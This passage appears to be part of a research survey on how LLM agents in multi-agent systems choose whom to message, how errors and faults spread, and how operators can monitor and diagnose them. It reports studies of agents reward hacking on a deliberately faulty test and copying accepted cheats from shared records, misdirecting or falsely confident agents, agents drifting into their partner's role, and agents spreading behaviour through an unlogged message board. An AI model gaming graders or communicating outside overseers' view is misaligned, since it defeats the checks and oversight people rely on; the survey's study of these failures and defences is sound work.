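| Qwen3.5 35B | 20.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 40.6 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 12B | 56.2 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 71.3 | 30.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 72.8 | 38.9 |

GraphHarness solves more problems than broadcast with the three Qwen models but far fewer with the other three. Across all six models, broadcast solves an average of 46.2% and GraphHarness 38.6%. GraphHarness is more efficient with every model, so it may be the better choice where messages must be limited.

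The program also helps broadcast by removing rejections and writing a valid request when the model fails to produce one. Measuring the effect of this help would require giving the same help to agents that choose a single neighbour.

Some of the reporting is inconsistent. The main table lists Q-routing's scores under Qwen3.8, but the appendix lists the same three figures under Gemma 12B. Cheng and colleagues also discuss separate tests of memory, tools and skills, and conclude that central access to information gives the highest success, but their main table covers only tools and has no score for a central registry. The closest test used an agent that knew the shortest route to every tool. It solved only about a third of the tasks, though the agents along the route still made their own decisions. When the program gave all of them the same directions, success with Muse Glimmer fell from 33.6%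 to 5.1%, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Training the language model itself worked badly. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B in three ways. The model succeeded 0.8% of the time after imitating good runs, and 0.5% after reinforcement learning, in which it tries a task several times and learns to favour the choices that earned the most reward. It succeeded 5.7% of the time after learning from a copy of itself that could see the right route.

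Model size doesn't fully explain the results, although a 4B model is much smaller than the 27B model in the main comparison. With the 0.8B model, the untrained agent solved 1.5% of the tasks, and agents trained in three different ways solved 0.4%, 0.2% and 3.3%. GraphHarness solved 35.1% with the same model.

The choice of training examples may be part of the problem. To select runs for imitation, Cheng and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 1 on correctness, collaboration and efficiency, averaged the scores with efficiency given triple weight, and kept runs that averaged at least 0.5. A run with no correct results and no collaboration could therefore qualify with an efficiency of 0.84, since 3 × 0.84 / 5 = 0.504. They also left out every broadcast run to avoid teaching the model to flood the network, but this removed many of the successes. The reward for reinforcement learning required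 at least some correct results, which prevents the model from earning a reward by giving up. But if all eight attempts at a task fail completely, the model has nothing to learn from.

### Misdirection and conflicting advice

Routes learned from other agents can be wrong. When one agent in the network deliberately forwarded requests to the least promising neighbour, GraphHarness's success rate fell from 53.7% to 22.5%. It fell to 13.5% with two such agents and 3.2% with three. The damage was greatest when the misdirecting agents had many neighbours or connected different parts of the network.

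In another test, the agents formed a ring, so each had only two neighbours to choose from, and each received two recommendations per request. Success was 27.2% when one recommendation pointed towards the tool and the other pointed away from it. Cheng and colleagues compare this with 53.7% when both recommendations were right. However, all three scores for the condition with two right recommendations match GraphHarness's main results to the decimal, although the main tests used different networks and gave no such recommendations. It is unclear whether they measured this baseline on the ring, so the true effect of conflicting recommendations could be larger or smaller.

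### Training a small network to choose

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, left the language model unchanged and trained a separate, small neural network to make the routing decisions. In each round, it gives every agent one of six actions. A later system, ACTS, by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, uses a different set of six:

| Closest move | Agent Q-Mix | ACTS |
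|---|---|---|
| Loopback | Work alone for this round | Work alone, then leave the exchange |
| Unicast | Query one agent; pass work to the next agent for checking; debate with one partner | Covered by selective sending |
| Multicast | None | Send to the most relevant agents |
| Broadcast | Send to everyone | Send to everyone |
| Termination | None, since the number of rounds is fixed | Switch off without running the model |
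| Requests for incoming messages | Collect from everyone | Collect from everyone; collect from the most relevant agents |

Both systems learn from a reward for right answers, minus a penalty for tokens. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, Jiang and colleagues used:

reward = 1.25 × accuracy − 0.10 × (tokens used / 10,000)

Another 5,000 tokens of discussion reduce the reward by 0.05, so they are worthwhile if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than four percentage points. The network thus learns a version of the value-of-information rule from practice, without any model having to estimate probabilities. The penalty stops growing at 10,000 tokens, so it does not discourage discussion beyond that point.

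The reward goes to the whole team, which makes it hard to tell which agent's choice helped. Agent Q-Mix learns a value for each agent's possible actions, and a formula that combines the values of the chosen actions into a team value. A higher value for one agent can never lower the team's value, so when each agent picks its own best action, the learned team value is maximised. But an agent's best action can't depend on what the others choose in the same round. For example, the formula can't represent a case where either the stock agent or the transport agent should announce a delay, but not both.

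Jiang and colleagues trained the network on 15 problems from each of three fields and tested it with teams of three agents. With GPT-OSS-120B, Agent Q-Mix averaged 72.7% over seven sets of problems, compared with 68.6% for AutoGen and 48.7% for a single agent. It mostly chose broadcast for hard mathematics and often had the agents work alone on programming problems that the model could already solve. For general knowledge questions, it used both queries to one agent and debates between pairs of agents. When one agent deliberately gave wrong answers to those questions, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.0%, a difference of two questions out of 70.

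### What ACTS adds

In Agent Q-Mix, a fixed rule picks an agent's partner after the agent chooses an action such as "query one agent". ACTS also learns which partners to choose. Its network gives each possible partner a relevance score, which depends partly on the agents' roles, and selects the partners that score above the average. Suppose the order agent's scores are 0.50 for transport, 0.30 for stock, 0.10 for customs, and 0.05 each for finance and legal. The average is 0.20, so a selective message goes to transport and stock.

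ACTS also ends the exchange when fewer than half of the agents remain. An agent that switches off or works alone takes no further part. ACTS uses a different formula for the team's value, one that accounts for who is sending messages to whom.

| Method | GPT-OSS-120B: accuracy | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 57.77% | 56.79% |
| Agent Q-Mix | 71.83% | 63.24% |
| ACTS | 75.01% | 69.43% |

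These are averages over nine sets of problems. ACTS also used 15.42% fewer tokens than Agent Q-Mix with GPT-OSS-120B and 13.84% fewer with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The routing choices ACTS learned depend on the task. On HotpotQA, where the agents have to combine several documents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents switched off in 4.2% of cases and broadcast in 22.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions where discussion barely helped, they switched off in 21.3% and broadcast in 12.1%. ACTS still used 54% more tokens per question than a single agent and answered about two more of the 250 questions correctly.

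All these tests used three agents, which is too few to show whether ACTS can choose a group. With two possible partners, only one can score above the average, so every selective message is a unicast. If only one partner is left, its score equals the average and the rule selects nobody.

The comparison with a single agent also depends heavily on the set-up. On the AIME 2026 mathematics problems, Jiang and colleagues report 20% for a single GPT-OSS-120B agent and 60% for Agent Q-Mix. Li and colleagues report 86.7% and 90% for the same model and method, a difference of one problem in 30. A designer should check that the single agent is working as well as it can before crediting a gain to better routing.

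Li and colleagues also tried ACTS with the older formula for the team's value. With both models, this version's average accuracies exactly matched those of Agent Q-Mix, even though it kept the other parts of ACTS. Either those parts contribute nothing without the new formula, or the figures come from the same runs.

### Passing a task along a chain

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Runtime Collaboration for Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems*, present BiRouter, in which one agent at a time works on the task and then chooses its successor. It knows only the task's history and the descriptions of the agents it can reach. A small network gives each candidate an importance score, for how relevant it is to the whole task, and a gap score, for how well it fits as the next step. The program combines them with the candidate's reputation:

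score = reputation × (0.3 × importance + 0.7 × gap)

Suppose the stock agent has just found the goods. For the next step, the transport agent has an importance of 0.9 and a gap score of 0.8, while the finance agent has 0.3 and 0.2. If both have a reputation of 1, transport scores 0.83 and finance 0.23. BiRouter converts these scores into probabilities. If these are the only candidates, transport has a 65% chance of being selected, which drops to 55% if its reputation falls to 0.5.

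The agent chooses the recipient before writing its message, so it can include what that recipient needs. This isn't possible when a program matches needs to offers after the messages are written. One of the candidates is a "Finisher", which sums up the answer and ends the task, so the agent stops by choosing it as the recipient.

BiRouter's network was trained on questions from 115 fields. A language model invented the questions and suitable sequences of agents for each question, and the network learned to reproduce these sequences. In the training data, the next agent in a sequence has a gap score of 1, the one after that 1/2, and the following one 1/3. The network doesn't learn from completed tasks, which affect routing only through each agent's reputation. A language model adjusts this reputation after judging the agent's work.

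When agents had only local information, BiRouter solved 92.0% of a set of school mathematics problems with 2.8 million tokens. The best alternative in that test, DyLAN, solved 88.0% with 6.3 million. BiRouter solved 94.1% when every agent was available at every step, so having only local information lowered its score by about two points. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and problems that current models solve easily.

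### Learning what to write

Training can also improve the messages themselves. *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (Turkcan, 2026) describes TalkMesh, in which up to 32 small models solve the same problem independently. A trained scorer estimates how likely each solution is to be right. The agent with the highest score broadcasts a short hint, and agents that score below 0.5 revise their solutions. An agent keeps its revision only if it scores higher than the original. The agents then vote, with higher-scoring solutions given more weight. Neighbours repeatedly average their vote counts until nearly all of them reach the same result, so the team needs no coordinator.

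Fixed rules determine which agents speak and which listen, while reinforcement learning improves the hints and revisions. The reward for a revision is +1 if it corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. The reward for a hint is the average of its listeners' revision rewards. If two of four listeners correct their answers, one changes a right answer to a wrong one, and one makes no change, the hint's reward is (1 + 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.25.

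The table shows accuracy for 32 agents as each part of the system is added:

| Model and problems | Simple majority vote | Weighted vote | With untrained hints | With trained hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, school mathematics | 56.8% | 65.5% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harder mathematics | 37.8% | 41.7% | 45.0% | 46.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B, harder mathematics | 49.2% | 59.0% | 66.0% | 72.2% |

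The largest gain in each row comes from the weighted vote, which needs no hints. Training the hints and revisions adds 1.3 to 6.2 points.

The scorer also partly protected the team against dishonest agents. When four of eight agents submitted the same wrong answer and claimed 99% confidence, the majority vote was never right. When the agents ignored the claimed confidence and rescored every solution themselves, the Qwen3.5-0.8B team was right 50.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% without the attack.

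Turkcan concludes that a message helps when the agent that has to act needs information it can't observe and another agent can send it. In a simulation of traffic lights at 16 junctions, each agent saw only its own junction. In the ten most severe scenarios, warnings about blocked roads cut the average delay per person by about 24 seconds. In two other tests, where agents could already see what they needed, messages made no clear difference. Like the traffic agents, the order agent lacks information it needs, because it can't see the warehouse.

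### What training does to autonomy and control

A trained agent can keep all its options and choose among them without asking anyone, so it has as much autonomy as before. The operator, however, may not be able to find out why it chose as it did:

| Method | What the operator can read | What changes during work |
|---|---|---|
| Q-routing | Every estimate in the table | The estimates, unless the operator freezes them |
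| GraphHarness | The agents' summaries and notes, but not how the model weighs them | The notes |
| BiRouter | Three numbers for each candidate, but not how the network produced two of them | Reputations |
| Agent Q-Mix and ACTS | The chosen action and the value of each alternative | Nothing after training |
| TalkMesh | The scores, hints and revisions | Nothing after training |

To find out why the order agent chose finance, an operator could look up the estimates in a Q-routing table, 8.5 for finance and 10 for customs, and correct either one. With ACTS, the operator could see only that "switch off" had a higher value than "broadcast". No single number in its network represents the reason, so correcting one mistake risks changes elsewhere.

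In Agent Q-Mix and ACTS, the small network makes the choice, not the language model. In ACTS, this network receives only 51 numbers describing each agent's situation. Of these, 32 represent the task, 16 identify the agent, and the other three show whether the agent has answered, how many links it has, and how many tokens the team has used. None of them represents what any agent has written. If the stock agent replied that the goods were sold out, nothing in the network's input would show that the question to the transport agent was now pointless. To score its options, ACTS also combines data from all the agents, which could be a problem if they belong to different companies.

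The operator can test a policy even if they can't read it. After training, ACTS always picks the action with the highest value, so the same 51 numbers for each agent and the same earlier rounds lead to the same choices. The operator can run it on a thousand past questions and count how often it broadcasts or switches an agent off. The program can also block an action whatever its value. A policy that keeps learning is harder to test because it may behave differently a week later, but a fixed one can go out of date when another agent changes. The operator could let the policy learn from new cases and repeat the tests before each update takes effect.

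For the holds, the designer can use a simple count of which colleague placed each one, instead of a neural network. The order agent keeps asking until it finds the colleague that placed the hold, so each case adds one reliable entry to the count, even if the first guess was wrong. The count therefore avoids Q-routing's problem of never correcting the estimates for routes it doesn't use. If customs placed 60 of the last 100 holds, the program can move customs to the front of the list, and anyone who reads the count can see why.

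## Limiting the damage from wrong, lost or harmful messages

Even the best route can carry a wrong message. Suppose the stock agent reports that the goods will be packed on Wednesday, when its database has Thursday afternoon. The only lorry that arrives by Friday leaves on Thursday morning, so the goods will miss it. How far the mistake spreads depends on the stock agent's next move:

| Move | Where the mistake goes | Who could catch it |
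|---|---|---|
| Loopback | Nowhere, until the stock agent reports | The stock agent, if it rereads the record |
| Unicast | To the order agent, then to transport, then to the customer | Each recipient in turn |
| Multicast | To the chosen group at once | Any member of the group |
| Broadcast | To all five colleagues at once | Any of the five |
| Termination | Nowhere new, but it stays in the final answer | A checking program, or the customer |

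A broadcast spreads the mistake fastest but also gives more agents a chance to notice it. If each of five recipients has an independent 10% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An agent that notices still has to object before the others act. In this case the chance that any of them notices is probably much lower, because none of the five can look up packing times.

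*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of errors with two rates. β is the chance that an agent picks up an error from a given neighbour in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it. If every agent has *k* neighbours and few agents are wrong so far, the model simplifies to:

share of agents in error next round ≈ (1 − δ + βk) × share now

Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. If six agents form a ring, each has two neighbours, so *k* is 2. The share then shrinks by 10% per round and the error dies out. If all six receive each other's messages, *k* is 5 and the share grows by 20% per round.

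*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. False information inserted into one channel of a simulated customer-service team turned a right decision into a wrong one about 35% of the time when the agents formed a chain, but only about 10% when they were all connected. The two results are compatible because the false information in *MESA* entered through a single channel, so agents could compare it with correct messages from elsewhere. After a broadcast, every recipient has the same mistake. A list of permitted recipients therefore slows the spread of errors, but it can also remove the messages that would have exposed them.

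### Messages that arrive late, incomplete or not at all

A message can also go wrong on its way. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately damaged messages between agents doing 100 tasks, which included online shopping, running a web shop, answering questions about a forum, repairing software and office work. The agents ran on three models and in three AutoGen workflows:

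- In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the decision.
- The flat workflow adds a direct line from the worker to the deciding agent.
- In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor assigns the work, then checks the evidence and decides.

The main experiment tested six kinds of fault: a request to the worker could be lost, or the worker's evidence could be lost, arrive too late, arrive with parts missing, contain false content, or be an old message sent again. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in task failure, though some of those tasks would have failed anyway. Among tasks that succeeded without a fault, adding one caused failure about 97% of the time in the sequential and hierarchical workflows, and 37% to 62% of the time in the flat one, depending on the model.

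The flat workflow did better because the direct line carried a second copy of the evidence. When the evidence sent to the verifier was lost, the flat workflow succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the sequential one. When the fault occurred before the worker had any evidence to send, the difference was less than one point. Switching to the flat workflow fixed 19% to 27% of the failed runs, while changing the model fixed at most 4.5%.

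The most harmful fault depended on the task. These are the failure rates in the flat workflow:

| Task | False content | Parts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Forum questions | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100% |
| Software repair | 3.1% | 100% |

The figures for missing parts partly reflect the scoring, because a run could count as a failure if required evidence was missing, even when the answer was right. In one forum task, for example, the answer was as expected, but the verifier had accepted a message that lacked three required fields.

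Missing parts were also the hardest fault to notice. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the work continues without any immediate sign of trouble. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by missing parts were silent, compared with 26.3% of those caused by false content and none of those caused by late or lost evidence. An agent can carry on with part of a message but usually has to stop if it receives nothing.

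Two protections worked against different faults, and neither rescued any of the runs that the other did. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% for those faults. Checking the evidence, and fetching it again if something was missing or inconsistent, raised success from 55.6% to 100% for missing parts and from 50.0% to 100% for evidence with the wrong identifying details.

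Fetching evidence again helps only if the new copy arrives by a route without the fault. In the sequential workflow, protection rescued all 18 runs when only the first delivery was faulty, but none when the fault also affected the replacement. In the flat workflow, the direct line still rescued all 18 runs, but no longer did so once the fault affected that line too.

In the shipping example, a program can reject any reply from the stock agent that lacks the order number, the warehouse or the packing time. But "Wednesday" is a valid entry, so this check would miss the stock agent's mistake. To catch it, the program has to look up the packing time in the database, because asking the stock agent to repeat its message would probably produce "Wednesday" again.

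### How hearing others weakens judgement

A second opinion is most useful if the agent forms it before reading the first. If five agents each have an independent 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. If four of them copy the first, all five always agree, but they are right only 70% of the time.

This happens to some extent when agents discuss a question. Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debate among identical agents amplified errors and often did worse than a single agent on hard problems. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that debate doesn't consistently beat a vote.

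Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, measured both the help and the harm from messages. Three agents first answered each question alone. The program saved their answers, then let each agent revise its own with or without a message from one of the others. The table shows results for the small model Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions where one agent, sender or receiver, was right and the other was wrong.

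| Message received | Wrong agent corrected its answer | Right agent kept its answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| Colleague's answer | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| Colleague's answer and reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% |

With the full reasoning, agents changed their minds far more often, but their decisions hardly improved. The average of the rates at which right agents kept their answers and wrong agents corrected theirs rose only from 59.5% to 61.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. More careful instructions made agents change their minds less often. When agents had to check each claim against the question in a fixed order, right agents kept their answers 67.2% of the time, but wrong agents corrected theirs only 56.9% of the time.

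If several agents can answer a question independently, the program should collect their answers before any of them reads another's. For example, two agents might both read the customer's contract to decide whether "by Friday" includes Friday afternoon. This doesn't apply to dependent questions, such as those sent to the stock and transport agents.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents and six main models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed or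 report the fault.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each other's code, in which a program labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. When their record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Agents that saw a cheat might have been working on problems where cheating was more tempting anyway. Vaid therefore also wrote the records in advance and changed one thing at a time. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% with the much older GPT-4.1. Luna's 44% rate without an example to copy was probably due to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid removed that sentence, Luna agents with an empty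 record rarely cheated.

Rejecting cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. A rejected submission left in the record still shows the next agent how to pass the test. Vaid didn't test removing rejected cheats from the record, which seems the obvious next step.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came early enough. When the record contained one cheat without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

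Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 were always honest. Of the other agents, 44% cheated if at least one neighbour had cheated, compared with 2% if none had. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings.

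These networks are weaker evidence than the written records that exposure causes cheating, because the spread of cheating itself determined which agents had cheating neighbours. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem and the model. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

A shared record works like a broadcast to every agent that later opens it, including agents that join after the sender has finished. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a library. Agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. A designer should therefore keep work out of the shared record until it has passed a check that the agents can't see.

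Starting each task with an empty context may also help. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate for agents that had seen no cheat.

### Agents that take on their partner's role

In a long exchange, an agent can start to write as if it had the other agent's job. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied this in more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer's agent and a seller's agent negotiating over hotel rooms, cars or supplies. In one, the customer's agent began to offer a hotel package, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

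Such echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of sale. It began after seven or eight turns on average. Models that reasoned before answering echoed nearly as often as those that didn't (32.8% against 37.7%), and more reasoning made no difference. Instructions to represent only the customer's interests slightly reduced echoing in some models.

A check on whether the task was finished would not detect echoing, because a hotel room booked on bad terms still counts as a booking. About 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, and Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues looked for echoing only among these.

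The best remedy was to make each agent state its role in a separate field of every reply, which cut echoing to about 9%. That figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the researchers couldn't test the method on the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, echoed in only 2% to 10% of conversations even without the remedy, so the problem may be smaller with current models. The risk is also lower for the shipping question, which needs only two short exchanges, than for an order agent that haggles with a supplier's agent over a new delivery date.

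### Checking a system before and during use

A designer can look for these faults with four checks. The first and fourth continue for as long as the system runs, while the second and third take place before it goes into use and after every change to its agents or links.

**1. The system should log every routing decision, including decisions to send nothing.** Each entry should give the sender, the recipient, the reason for the choice, and the text both as sent and as received. A program can search the log for replies with missing fields, for duplicates and misrouted messages like those in *CypherMAS*, and for requests that keep moving away from their target, as with the misdirecting agents in *DecArena*.

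It should do this for successful runs as well. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the flat workflow succeeded in every run, but in 97.2% of them an agent accepted faulty evidence, and those runs succeeded only because of the direct line.

The log misses anything agents exchange outside the official channels. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that apparently spread unwanted behaviour through a message board they had found on their own. The stated reasons may also be wrong, since a model's explanation of a choice can omit what caused it.

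**2. The program compares each run with a matched run without messages.** It saves an agent's first answer, then has the agent revise it twice from the same starting point, once with the message and once without. Without the message-free revision, we could mistake improvements that came from thinking again for effects of the message.

The designer should count the gains and losses separately. On the medical questions, the agents were right only with full messages in 86 cases and only without them in 75. A comparison of overall accuracy would have shown only the net gain of 11 out of 720.

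The check needs questions with known answers. Li, Yang and colleagues tested only single messages between two agents, so their method doesn't show how an error grows as several agents pass it on. Their agents all had the same question and could each answer it alone. By contrast, an order agent without messages will nearly always fail the shipping question. That failure shows that it needs the stock agent, but not whether it would notice a mistake in the stock agent's reply.

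**3. Finding the channels the result depends on.** *MESA* ranks every channel by eight measures. Six describe the channel's place in the communication graph, such as how many of the shortest routes use it and whether messages have another route. The other two measure how far accuracy on ordinary tasks falls when the channel is removed, and when its messages are replaced with text that contains no information. If replacing the stock agent's replies cuts the order agent's right answers from 90% to 40%, and replacing the legal agent's replies changes nothing, the stock agent's replies need checking first.

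Harm was concentrated in a few channels. In the customer-service team, the most sensitive 20% of channels accounted for 59% of the cases in which false information changed the outcome. The 10% of channels that *MESA* ranked highest covered 33.9% of these cases, compared with 15.5% for channels picked at random. Ranking channels by the six graph measures alone covered only 16.9%, so a designer can't identify the important channels just from a diagram.

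Li, Domico and colleagues then put a program that detects unsupported claims on the top 20% of channels. It prevented 32.2% of the wrong outcomes, nearly as many as the 34.0% it prevented when it monitored every channel. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was 93.3% with the top 20% of channels monitored and 90.9% with all of them, because the detector also blocks some correct messages. Even on every channel, it failed to prevent two thirds of the wrong outcomes, so better detection would help more than wider coverage.

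The ranking is less useful when many agents have the same information, since no single channel then matters much. It also needs channels that stay the same from run to run, and it leaves out false information that enters through a tool or an agent's stored memory. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how each agent responds to errors in its input and combines these measurements to predict how errors will affect the whole system. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean identical rankings. All the tests used Qwen models.

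**4. An operator can use the communication graph to locate a fault.** They follow the logged messages backwards from the wrong answer until they reach an agent whose inputs were right but whose output was wrong. In the shipping example, the order agent correctly repeated the transport agent's answer, and the transport agent picked the right lorry for goods packed on Wednesday. The mistake began with the stock agent, which reported Wednesday although its database had Thursday. The operator doesn't need to examine agents with no path to the order agent.

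When there are thousands of runs, a model has to do the first reading of the logs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* that typical failures differ with the shape of the graph. Agents in a pipeline tend to withhold or ignore information, teams with a central agent have trouble verifying results, and agents that share a message pool drift from the task's requirements. Their system infers the graph from the log, then gives the diagnosing model a description of the usual failures for that shape.

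This doubled a small model's score from 0.173 to 0.346, on a scale where 1 means finding every failure of all 14 types with no false alarms. The larger GPT-5.4 improved only from 0.372 to 0.399, even when given the correct graph. In the main data, each shape came from a single framework, so some of the failures typical of a shape may come from the framework instead.

At these scores, the diagnosis is only good enough to suggest where to look first. It identifies the type of failure but not the agent or step responsible. For example, it might show that one agent ignored information from another, but the operator would still have to trace the messages back to find out which agent did.
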